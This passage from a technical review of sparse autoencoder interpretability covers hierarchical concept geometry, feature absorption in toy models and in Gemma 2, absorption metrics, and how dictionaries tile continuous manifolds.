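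The second reason explains only some of the predicted relations. If the vectors for animal, mammal and bird were all orthogonal by chance, the difference between bird and mammal would be orthogonal to animal, but the difference between mammal and animal would not be, because it contains animal with a minus sign. For vectors of equal length, its cosine similarity to animal would be about −0.71. Consistent with this, Park, the paper's first author, replied to the post that pairing each child with a random parent in the revised experiments gave similarities that were clearly not zero.

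The objection also includes a harder case, which uses invented categories. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal unit vectors, one category contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $a$ alone is a subcategory. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the parent is $(a+b+c)/3$ and the child is $a$. The parent's dot product is 1/3 with the child and also 1/3 with itself, so the increment from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent. This happens simply because the child's tokens are also among the parent's, however meaningless the categories are. (The post adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, and the parent-increment relation then fails, but averaging gives the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

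Park accepts that this happens. Shuffling the token vectors among the words destroys their meaning but keeps the categories nested, and the right angles survived the shuffle. The researchers therefore split the data when estimating each concept's vector, so that the child's sample no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. After that change, only the real vectors kept the right angles. Park also pointed out that the post's plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Once that vector was estimated, the similarity between sadness and sadness-minus-joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. The similarity between sadness and joy was 0.22, which would fit two siblings that share an "emotion" component but doesn't show that they are opposites.

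The right angles therefore seem to be real, but their cause is less clear. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the split-sample test on Gemma 2B and confirmed the result. They then built vectors without a language model, assuming only that how often two words occur near each other falls exponentially with their distance in WordNet. These vectors showed nearly the same pattern. Their angles were slightly off 90° even without noise, whereas Park and colleagues' theory requires exact right angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies. A right angle between parent and increment is thus weak evidence that the model uses the two separately.

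Their theory also predicts that word vectors vary most along the directions that separate the broadest categories. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the direction with the most variation separates plants from animals, and the next directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in many 15-word hierarchies from WordNet, both in simple word embeddings and in Gemma's token vectors. If the activations inside a model have the same order, a small dictionary would reduce its error most by capturing broad distinctions first, as refinement assumes. But Nava and Wyart did not train any sparse autoencoders to test this.

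This evidence concerns the output layer and concepts expressed in a single token, whereas most sparse autoencoders work on activations from middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method of Park and colleagues cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player, and studies hierarchies across the intermediate layers instead. According to Nava and Wyart, that work shows a linear transformation can predict a general concept's representation from a specific one's. This relation is looser than a right angle, because a linear transformation may rotate and stretch vectors as well as remove a component.

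### Criteria for a genuine sub-concept

A child latent should at least add something of its own to the parent. To isolate this, a researcher can remove the part of the child's decoder direction that lies along the parent's:

$$r_i = d_i - (d_i \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the parent's direction with length 1. In the worked example, this leaves $c_i/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 0.71 and is different for each child. Two near-duplicates of one latent would leave nearly the same remainder.

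In practice, $\hat{p}$ has to come from the parent latent in the smaller dictionary, which tends to point along the average of the children and so contains a little of each. With only two children, removing that average leaves two remainders of length 0.5 that point in exactly opposite directions, so they represent the contrast between algebra and geometry rather than either alone. Latents that tile a continuous scale also leave distinct remainders, so this criterion alone cannot establish refinement.

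The remainder should also have its own effect on what the model does. By the standard of Park and colleagues' definition, moving an activation from the algebra remainder towards the geometry remainder should change the odds between those two subjects without making the text less mathematical. Bricken and colleagues' digit latent for base64, which makes another digit less likely, partly meets this standard.

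One can test a possible composite such as "blue square" by adding the blue and square directions together and comparing the change in output with the sum of the changes from adding each alone. If the joint change is no larger than that sum, there is little reason to think that the model treats the combination as a concept. An additional effect would support the narrow label. Bricken and colleagues suggest an effect of this kind for "the" in physics.

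Finally, the boundaries between children should recur across seeds and somewhat different widths. Recurrence doesn't rule out composites, because the same data and sparsity penalty can produce the same composites every time.

Varying $\lambda$ at a fixed width is more informative on this point. In the example where the child's strength varied, composites gave a lower loss only above a penalty of roughly 0.2. A narrow latent that is replaced by two broader ones as the penalty falls is therefore probably a composite. But where parent and child always occur at the same strengths, composites give a lower loss at every positive $\lambda$, so varying it will not reveal them.

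## When a specific latent absorbs a general one

Composite latents replace a parent latent entirely only if the parent feature always occurs with one of its children. Many parent features also occur alone, or with a child too rare to have its own latent. The parent latent then remains but doesn't fire on inputs where a composite latent already represents the parent feature, which is called feature absorption.

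### Four features, two of them nested

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in the earlier four-feature toy dataset. Each feature is a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the other three, and is either absent or present at strength 1. An input is the sum of the features present. Feature 0 occurs in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. When all four occur independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovers them perfectly. Each feature gets one latent, whose encoder and decoder point the same way.

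The researchers then made feature 1 a child of feature 0. It still occurs on 5% of inputs, but only when feature 0 is present. Features 2 and 3 kept their clean latents, while the other two latents changed:

| | Encoder: fires when | Decoder: adds |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| Latent 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |

The reconstruction is as good as before. The difference lies in the 5% of inputs that contain both features, where one latent now fires instead of two. For these two latents, the costs work out as follows:

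| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected L0 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Expected L1 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05√2 ≈ 0.27 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of feature 0's inputs on which latent 0 fires | 100% | 80% |

Latent 1 fires with strength √2, like the composite latents in the earlier example. The loss includes only the L1 term and the squared error, so the gap in latent 0's coverage does not increase it.

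### Why the loss favours absorption

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). They consider the encoder weights and decoder directions

$$w_0 = p - \delta c, \quad w_1 = c, \qquad d_0 = p, \quad d_1 = c + \delta p$$

If the input is $p$ alone, latent 0 fires with strength 1 and latent 1 stays silent. If the input is $p + c$, latent 0 fires with strength $1-\delta$ and latent 1 with strength 1, which gives the reconstruction

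$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The error is therefore zero for every $\delta$, while the activations on this input add up to $2 - \delta$. As long as the child sometimes occurs, L1 falls as absorption increases and is lowest at $\delta = 1$.

The proof lets $d_1$ grow longer than 1, which makes absorption look somewhat better than it is. In the toy example, the expected L1 would fall to 0.25 instead of 0.27. With decoder directions of length 1, the activations on $p + c$ add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum also decreases throughout, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion holds.

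Since every small increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss, even a dictionary that starts with clean latents would drift towards absorption. But the proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't rule out another arrangement with an even lower loss. Experiments show that training reaches absorption from random initial weights, but the proof doesn't establish this.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents, on 12 features. The parent occurs on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while the other ten features occur independently on 15% each. An input therefore contains 2.14 features on average, but the autoencoder could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption lowers the average number needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The trained dictionary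 showed clear absorption.

### Partial absorption

The strengths in the toy model are fixed, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary, latent 0 did not always go silent in the presence of feature 1:

| Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Latent 0 | Latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

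These figures are consistent with latent 1 adding about 0.78 of the parent's direction, however strong the parent is. Latent 0 supplies the remainder, 0.22 or 0.12, and switches off when there is none. The researchers call this *partial absorption*. Checking only whether latent 0 fires would reveal nothing wrong in the second and third rows, even though its strength is a very poor guide to the parent's strength.

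Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, feature 0 accompanied feature 1 only 95% of the time, and latent 0 fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Absorption can therefore affect any pair of features in which one usually accompanies the other, though it is weaker when there are exceptions.

### The missing "short"

The best-documented case in a language model comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues used prompts that give several words with their first letters ("tartan has the first letter: T") and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They recorded the activation at that last word and trained a linear probe, a classifier that works directly on the activations, to recognise words starting with S. The probe's weights give a direction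 for "starts with S" that doesn't depend on the dictionary.

Latent 6510 appears to represent words starting with S, and it classifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every word starting with S except "short", even though the probe can classify that word and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

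The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The similarity of 0.12 is also unlikely to be chance, since random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers estimated how much ablating each latent (setting its activation to zero) would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters. They kept the dictionary's reconstruction error in the activation so that inserting the dictionary would not itself change the answer. The estimated effect was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent.

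Latent 1085 also represents the word "short" itself, which might have explained the effect of ablating it. To test this, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect. The model thus relied on the "starts with S" component of latent 1085 to identify the first letter, while the latent that seemed to represent that concept did not activate.

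### Counting absorptions

To see how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate* for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with the k-sparse probe. If the letter has split into several latents, such as one for uppercase and one for lowercase, all of them count as main latents.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
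3. Estimate the ablation effect of each active latent on these tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that start with the letter and that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The similarity threshold of 0.025 is barely above what random directions produce, so it does little by itself to identify absorption. The researchers describe it as a quick filter that saves them from running ablations on latents that obviously don't qualify. Most absorbing latents they found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The ablation gap is the main test, and they report that any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0.

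"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and several trained for the study on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma dictionaries, the rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents fired per input. Rates varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

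Raising L0 improves recall but makes the latents less precise. At a low L0, first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Raising it made them miss fewer, but they also fired on words with other initials. The best compromise was roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but even at those values no latent matched the linear probe.

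The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would explain this, since switching off the true letter's latent has no effect if it is already inactive, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The absorption rate has three main limits. It works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect, even if absorption continues. The rate also misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the concept together, so it probably underestimates total absorption. Like the k-sparse probe, it also needs a labelled concept.

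### Projection instead of ablation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, addressed the first two of these limits. They replaced ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. Let $q$ be that direction with length 1, $M$ the set of main latents, and $A$ the other latents that contribute a positive amount. The score for one input is

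$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A} f_i(x)\, d_i\cdot q}{\sum_{i\in A} f_i(x)\, d_i\cdot q \;+\; \sum_{i\in M} f_i(x)\, d_i\cdot q}$$

The score applies only if the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains along $q$, and is zero otherwise. The final figure is the average over all inputs that the linear probe classifies correctly. (The published charts show 1 minus this average, so a higher value there means less absorption.)

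If latent 0 is the only main latent in the proof's example, the score on an input with both features is $\delta$. With varying strengths, the second row of the table above gives 0.78, but the original rate counts no absorption there because latent 0 fires. The projection also works at every layer and doesn't require a prompt that makes the model use the concept.

The score can count what a latent adds along the probe's direction even if the model doesn't use it. Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so dozens of active latents with small accidental overlaps can add up to a positive score without any absorption. It is safer to use the score to compare similar dictionaries than to read it as the percentage of a concept that other latents have absorbed.

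Their results for Gemma 2 2B agree with the earlier ones. Absorption increased with width in every design they tested, though only slightly in one built for hierarchies, and it decreased as L0 rose. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found a different pattern in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and used a stricter version of the score, which allows at most three absorbing latents and requires that together they supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. With 24,576 latents, raising L0 from 60 to 240 increased average first-letter absorption from 12% to 23% for TopK dictionaries and from 9% to 32% for BatchTopK. Absorption showed no steady trend with width. For TopK at an L0 of 120, it went from 14% to 22% to 13% as the width doubled twice.

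The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, and both the scoring rules and the models differ. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns in the small model Pythia-160M, and suggested that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. The claim that wide, sparse dictionaries absorb more is well supported for Gemma 2 2B but may not hold generally.

### From a few gaps to a complete split

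In a clean split, no general latent remains, and the child latents together cover the parent's inputs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. In absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs that fit its label. The paper's example is a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have their own latents.

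The two cases differ only in degree. Suppose feature 0, which occurs on 25% of inputs, has five children that occur on 5% each and never together. With no latents for the children, latent 0 fires on all of feature 0's inputs. Each time a child gets its own latent, latent 0 stops firing on another fifth of those inputs, so its coverage falls to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero. The latents that remain are the same composites that a clean split would produce. Each child latent adds the parent's direction, whether or not a parent latent still exists.

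The absorption rate sets a cutoff on this scale in its first step, k-sparse probing, where a latent joins the main latents if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose a general latent has no false positives and a single specific latent would fill its only gap. If the gap is a share $s$ of the parent's inputs, adding the specific latent raises F1 by $s/(2-s)$. This exceeds 0.03 once $s$ is above roughly 6%, and the procedure then treats the specific latent as part of an ordinary split. In the original toy model, where the gap is 20%, it would therefore count a split and no absorption. The rate is designed for gaps like "short", each of which is a tiny part of the concept.

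The term also has a conflicting use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply "absorption" to the opposite outcome, in which a shared parent direction replaces the separate children. They consider inputs with $k$ children active at once, each equal to the parent's direction plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$. Using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity and leaves no error. Using only the parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

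$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active children, the penalty must exceed 0.5. With only one active child, as in the "short" case, no penalty is high enough, because replacing one latent with another leaves the same number active. So their threshold cannot predict when a general latent will have gaps. Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish the two meanings.

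### When encoder and decoder disagree

Absorption leaves a trace in the weights, which might make it detectable without labels. In the toy model, the parent latent's encoder contains a negative share of the child's direction, which stops the latent from firing when the child is present. Its decoder points only along the parent's direction. The child latent's decoder contains a positive share of the parent's direction, but its encoder doesn't. In the proof, the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 1 without absorption ($\delta = 0$) to 0.71 at full absorption ($\delta = 1$).

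This asymmetry helps distinguish absorption from hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges features that occur together. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. The paper's test is to add new latents to a trained dictionary and continue training. If an existing decoder direction then loses a component along the new latents, the cause is hedging. If only the encoder gains a negative component, absorption is more likely.

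Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between encoder and decoder could be used to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes. For example, an encoder might subtract a direction that overlaps with its own because the latent would otherwise activate when it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues report a median similarity of 0.94 between encoder and decoder for selected latents at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. This corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.36 in the toy formula, but a minority of those latents could still have much stronger absorption. It is therefore more informative to check whether a particular general latent's encoder has a negative component along a particular specific latent.

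### Gaps with other causes

A general latent may also go silent for reasons unrelated to absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific, for instance when an adjective is added. This would be expected under absorption, since a more specific latent could take over. But the paper finds broadly similar losses in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, and concludes that absorption is an incomplete explanation. This argument depends on how well those dictionaries reduce absorption. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments, the same type of design had more first-letter absorption than TopK at all three values of L0, so similar losses don't rule absorption out. They do mean that a gap needs a test like the one for "short" before anyone attributes it to absorption.

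Tiling could plausibly leave gaps in a general latent's activations too, although this is an untested inference. Suppose the activation for any temperature is the sum of a shared "temperature" direction and a position on a curve. The shared direction acts as a parent feature because it is present at every temperature. A latent for freezing weather can reconstruct both the shared direction and its own stretch of the curve, so a general temperature latent doesn't need to fire there. The sparsity saving is the same as in the toy model, even though "freezing" is only a region of a continuous scale.

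Such a gap should cover one continuous stretch of temperatures, because a latent centred on one point of the curve can replace the general latent only near that point. If the shared part has length 1 and the curve is a circle of radius 1, the latent leaves a squared error of 0.03 for a point 10° away around the circle and 0.26 for a point 30° away. The gap should end where other latents reconstruct the activation better. A gap in "starts with S", by contrast, can consist of a single word.

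The absorption scores could also count plain tiling as absorption when there is no general latent. Suppose 20 latents cover a temperature scale, each firing alone on an equal share of it. The *SAEBench* procedure allows at most ten main latents. The other ten also contribute along the probe's "temperature" direction, so they would count as absorbing latents and the score would be 50%.

The closest to a test is an experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi, who extended the absorption score from first letters to ten families of concepts. Weekdays, months and colours may lie on manifolds, whereas countries and animals look more like ordinary categories. At an L0 of 120, three kinds of dictionary with one direction per latent had average absorption of 46% to 55%. A design that gives each unit several dimensions reduced this to 24%. The reduction doesn't establish that part of the score came from tiling,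 because the same design also had the lowest absorption at that L0 for first letters, which involve no continuous scale. The published figures average over all ten families, so they don't show whether weekdays and months have more gaps than countries and animals, or gaps of a different shape.

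## When the latents tile a continuous manifold

Refinement and absorption both involve several features. Tiling needs only one, provided its value varies continuously.

### Tiling a circle

Take a concept whose value is a position on a circle of radius 1, such as the time of day, and suppose all positions are equally common. A dictionary gives it $n$ latents with evenly spaced decoder directions, and only the nearest latent fires. If the input lies at an angle $\varphi$ from that latent's direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Each latent covers the angles from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, so the mean squared error is

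$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi \;=\; \frac12-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

| Latents on the circle | Stretch covered by each | Mean squared error | Average gain per latent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

Each additional latent on the circle lowers the loss a little further, however many there already are. For a discrete feature, by contrast, the first latent lowers the loss from 1 to $\lambda$ in the model of Michaud and colleagues described earlier, and a second gains nothing. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a ninth latent to the circle lowers the total loss more than adding the first latent for a missing discrete feature only if the circle's concept is more than about 90 times as common. For a seventeenth latent, it has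 to be more than about 620 times as common. Such ratios are not extreme in language, where some concepts occur constantly and others hardly ever.

The boundaries between these latents are arbitrary only if all positions are equally common. In that case, rotating all $n$ directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so one training run might divide the day at six o'clock and another at half past seven. If the inputs cluster around a few values, the lowest-error boundaries will tend to fall between the clusters, and the tiles will look more like categories.

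Four latents can also represent the circle exactly if two may fire at once. They point both ways along two perpendicular axes, because a latent cannot have a negative activation. No error remains for further latents to remove, but the activations now add up to 1.27 on average, whereas the minimum for a vector of length 1 is 1. If $n$ evenly spaced latents reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest ones, the average sum is

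$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.27, 1.05 and 1.01 for 4, 8 and 16 latents. An L1 penalty therefore also rewards finer tiling, though by less and less.

Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained dictionaries with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty on points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew from 4 to 8 to 24, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. In the exact solution, going from four latents to arbitrarily many lowers the loss by at most $0.27\lambda$, or 0.027 at $\lambda = 0.1$, compared with 0.9 for finding a missing discrete feature of the same frequency.

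### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues have names for these different solutions. In *subspace capture*, one small, fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold. Formally, a dictionary captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a group $S$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{M}$$

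Here $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold, not of the manifold itself. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it lies in a plane, so $k_{\mathcal{M}} = 2$. Below, "dimension" always means $k_{\mathcal{M}}$.

The four-latent solution is similar to capture in spirit, but it uses four latents where the definition allows two. Any manifold that surrounds the origin has this problem, because non-negative combinations of $k$ directions cannot reach every point in a $k$-dimensional space. At least $k+1$ directions are necessary, and the simplest arrangement has $2k$. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when the dictionary already contains a suitable group of $k$ latents, the latents' directions don't overlap too much, and the reconstruction error is low. Their proof uses an idealised procedure for choosing the activations, which can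 be negative. It therefore does not establish whether training produces such a group, or whether a real encoder would use it.

Tiling comes in two forms. In *shattering*, different regions of the manifold activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, as when only the nearest latent on the circle fires. In *dilution*, several latents fire at each point, neighbouring points share most of them, and no compact group accounts for the manifold. For a circle, the three cases might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

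| | Latents used anywhere on the circle | Latents firing at one point | What changes along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 4 | 2 | mostly the strengths |
| Shattering | 24 | 1 | which latent fires |
| Dilution | 24 | 6 | a few latents at a time |

According to Bhalla and colleagues, the number of latents in dilution is often about ten times the dimension. Their operational definitions combine the size of the group with whether its members tend to fire together or exclude one another. Both forms of tiling preserve the shape of the manifold and can have low reconstruction error, so the usual measures of dictionary quality don't distinguish them from capture.

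### A test with known manifolds

To find out which case occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), with six versions of each. They were scaled to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. The researchers trained nine TopK dictionaries with 512 latents each, using a different value of $k$ (the number of latents that may fire on an input) for each dictionary, from 3 to 25.

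They measure capture with a *restricted R²*. For each manifold, they select a few latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose decoder direction explains the most remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution. They then reconstruct that contribution using only the selected latents' activations and compute the share of its variance that the reconstruction explains. A value near 1 indicates capture when the number of selected latents is about the same as the number of dimensions of the manifold.

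The score was highest near $k=4$ and fell at lower and higher values. At high $k$, many redundant latents fired at each point (dilution).

The wording for low $k$ is less consistent. One caption describes the latents as "broadly shared" and the manifold as "shattered across unrelated groups", while another calls the regime tiling. But in the formal account of shattering, each latent covers its own patch of one manifold. The low-$k$ result seems to be a messier version, in which different regions activate different latents, but those latents are also active on other manifolds. It counts as shattering in that the active sets are nearly disjoint, but it isn't a clean partition like the one on the circle. The evidence is also thin, since 3 was the only value of $k$ tested below 4.

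Much of this work took place at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose accompanying post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, places dilution between shattering and capture because it ranks the three by how much different points share latents. The order is different as $k$ rises, with shattering first, then capture, then dilution.

The peak at $k=4$ is also hard to interpret as full capture. The manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, so the four present in an input have about 10.5 in total. With four active latents, each manifold gets one on average, and one latent can only reproduce multiples of its own direction. Almost nothing except the line segments can be captured exactly at every point this way. The value of 4 is better understood as a compromise, where the dictionary has too few active latents either to capture the manifolds exactly or to spread each one over many redundant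 latents. When Bhalla and colleagues examined which latents group together, the cleanest groups appeared at a $k$ of about 8 to 16, which fits the count of dimensions better.

### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared five designs: the standard one with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They also added text collections ordered by a property like formality or sentence length to the earlier sentences in which only one value varies.

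The restricted R² rose as Bhalla and colleagues added latents, but it levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. The non-negativity of latents can explain up to twice as many latents as dimensions. The excess they describe is much larger, which means that the dictionaries did not capture these manifolds compactly.

This result alone doesn't distinguish shattering from dilution, because a cleanly shattered manifold also needs many latents. The evidence for dilution is that individual latents cover limited regions that overlap, so several latents represent the same values. In Goodfire's example, the temperature manifold has a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end and another, for extreme heat and its effects, that fires at the other. Some latents are not local. For example, some of the latents for years respond to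 the last digit and so fire once every decade.

The published curve averages over concepts and designs, so it could hide a few manifolds that are captured compactly. The main analysis may also exaggerate dilution, because it includes only dictionaries that explain more than 85% of the variance in the activations. According to the paper's table, this cutoff excludes three of the six dictionaries with an L0 of 64 but none of the six with an L0 of 256. It therefore favours dictionaries in which more latents fire, which is where the synthetic test found dilution. Still, dictionaries from all five designs passed the cutoff, including some with an L0 of only 64, so the selection can hardly account for the whole effect.

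### Why variation in intensity can stop tiling

The toy results of Michaud and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained dictionaries on hollow spheres, whose points all lie at distance 1 from the centre. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss could still be falling at 10,000 latents. They then let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to a feature that can vary in intensity as well as in value. With this change, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

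They suggest that the latents form a basis for the subspace, with one latent for each direction of each axis. They also think varying intensity is the more realistic case, and say this is probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up most of a large dictionary.

The form of the encoder may explain the plateau. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when $w_i\cdot x$ exceeds some threshold. Suppose eight latents tile a circle of radius 1, each firing within 22.5° of its own direction. If each $w_i$ has length 1, the threshold has to be $\cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$. At radius 0.5, $w_i\cdot x$ never exceeds 0.5, so no latent fires. At radius 2, each latent fires up to 62° away from its direction, so two or three fire at every point. A threshold that tiles the circle at one intensity (radius) therefore leaves gaps or overlaps at others.

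A threshold of zero avoids this, because the sign of $w_i\cdot x$ doesn't depend on the radius. But each latent then fires on half the circle. Four such latents can reconstruct every point exactly at every radius. Eight evenly spaced ones can too, but in both cases the activations add up to 1.27 times the radius on average, so the extra four don't reduce the total. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the corresponding basis has $2d$ latents, which matches the observed plateau.

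If this explanation is right, the plateau depends on the encoder and shouldn't extend to TopK. A TopK encoder without offsets ranks latents against one another instead of comparing each with a fixed threshold. Doubling $x$ doubles every $w_i\cdot x$ and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same latents fire at every radius. Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK, but Bhalla and colleagues noticed a related difference on Llama's manifold for days of the week, where TopK latents divided the space by angle and L1 latents divided it by flat boundaries.

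The toy manifolds were also centred on the origin, and real ones may not be. Suppose the activation is $r(p+u)$, where $u$ is the position on the circle, $p$ is a direction of length 1 shared by all positions and at right angles to the circle, and $r$ is the intensity. Give latent $i$ the encoder weights $w_i = u_i - cp$, with $u_i$ the centre of its tile and $c$ a constant. Then

$$w_i\cdot x = r\,(u_i\cdot u - c)$$

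The latent fires whenever $u_i\cdot u$ exceeds $c$, a condition that depends on the position but not on $r$. So even a ReLU encoder with a threshold of zero can tile the circle at every intensity, provided the shared direction scales with the rest. There is some reason to expect this arrangement, because the weekday latent in the small GPT-2 dictionary points close to the average of the seven day latents in the wide one. That average would be zero if the day latents were evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin. This calculation shows only that an encoder could tile such a manifold, and experiments would have to establish whether training produces one that does.

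### How many directions does a manifold require?

Dalili and Mahdavi approach the question from the other side and ask how many decoder directions are unavoidable. They consider a feature that fills a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and suppose that at most $k$ latents may fire for it at once. Let $N$ be the smallest number of directions such that every point on the sphere lies within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. They prove that for $k<d$

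$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The argument compares areas. The points within $\varepsilon$ of a $k$-dimensional span form a thin band on the sphere, whose area shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{\,d-k}$. There are at most about $N^k$ ways to choose the $k$ directions, and all these bands together have to cover the sphere.

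The cost of precision depends heavily on $d$ and $k$. Halving the permitted error has these effects on the bound:

| Dimension $d$ | Latents that may fire at once, $k$ | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (circle) | 1 | × 2 |
| 3 (sphere) | 1 | × 4 |
| 3 | 2 | × 1.4 |
| 8 | 1 | × 128 |
| 8 | 4 | × 2 |
| 8 | 8 | no growth |

A direct calculation for the circle agrees with this. When only the nearest of $n$ latents fires, the worst error is $\sin(\pi/n)$, so it takes 32 latents to keep the error below 0.1 and 63 to keep it below 0.05.

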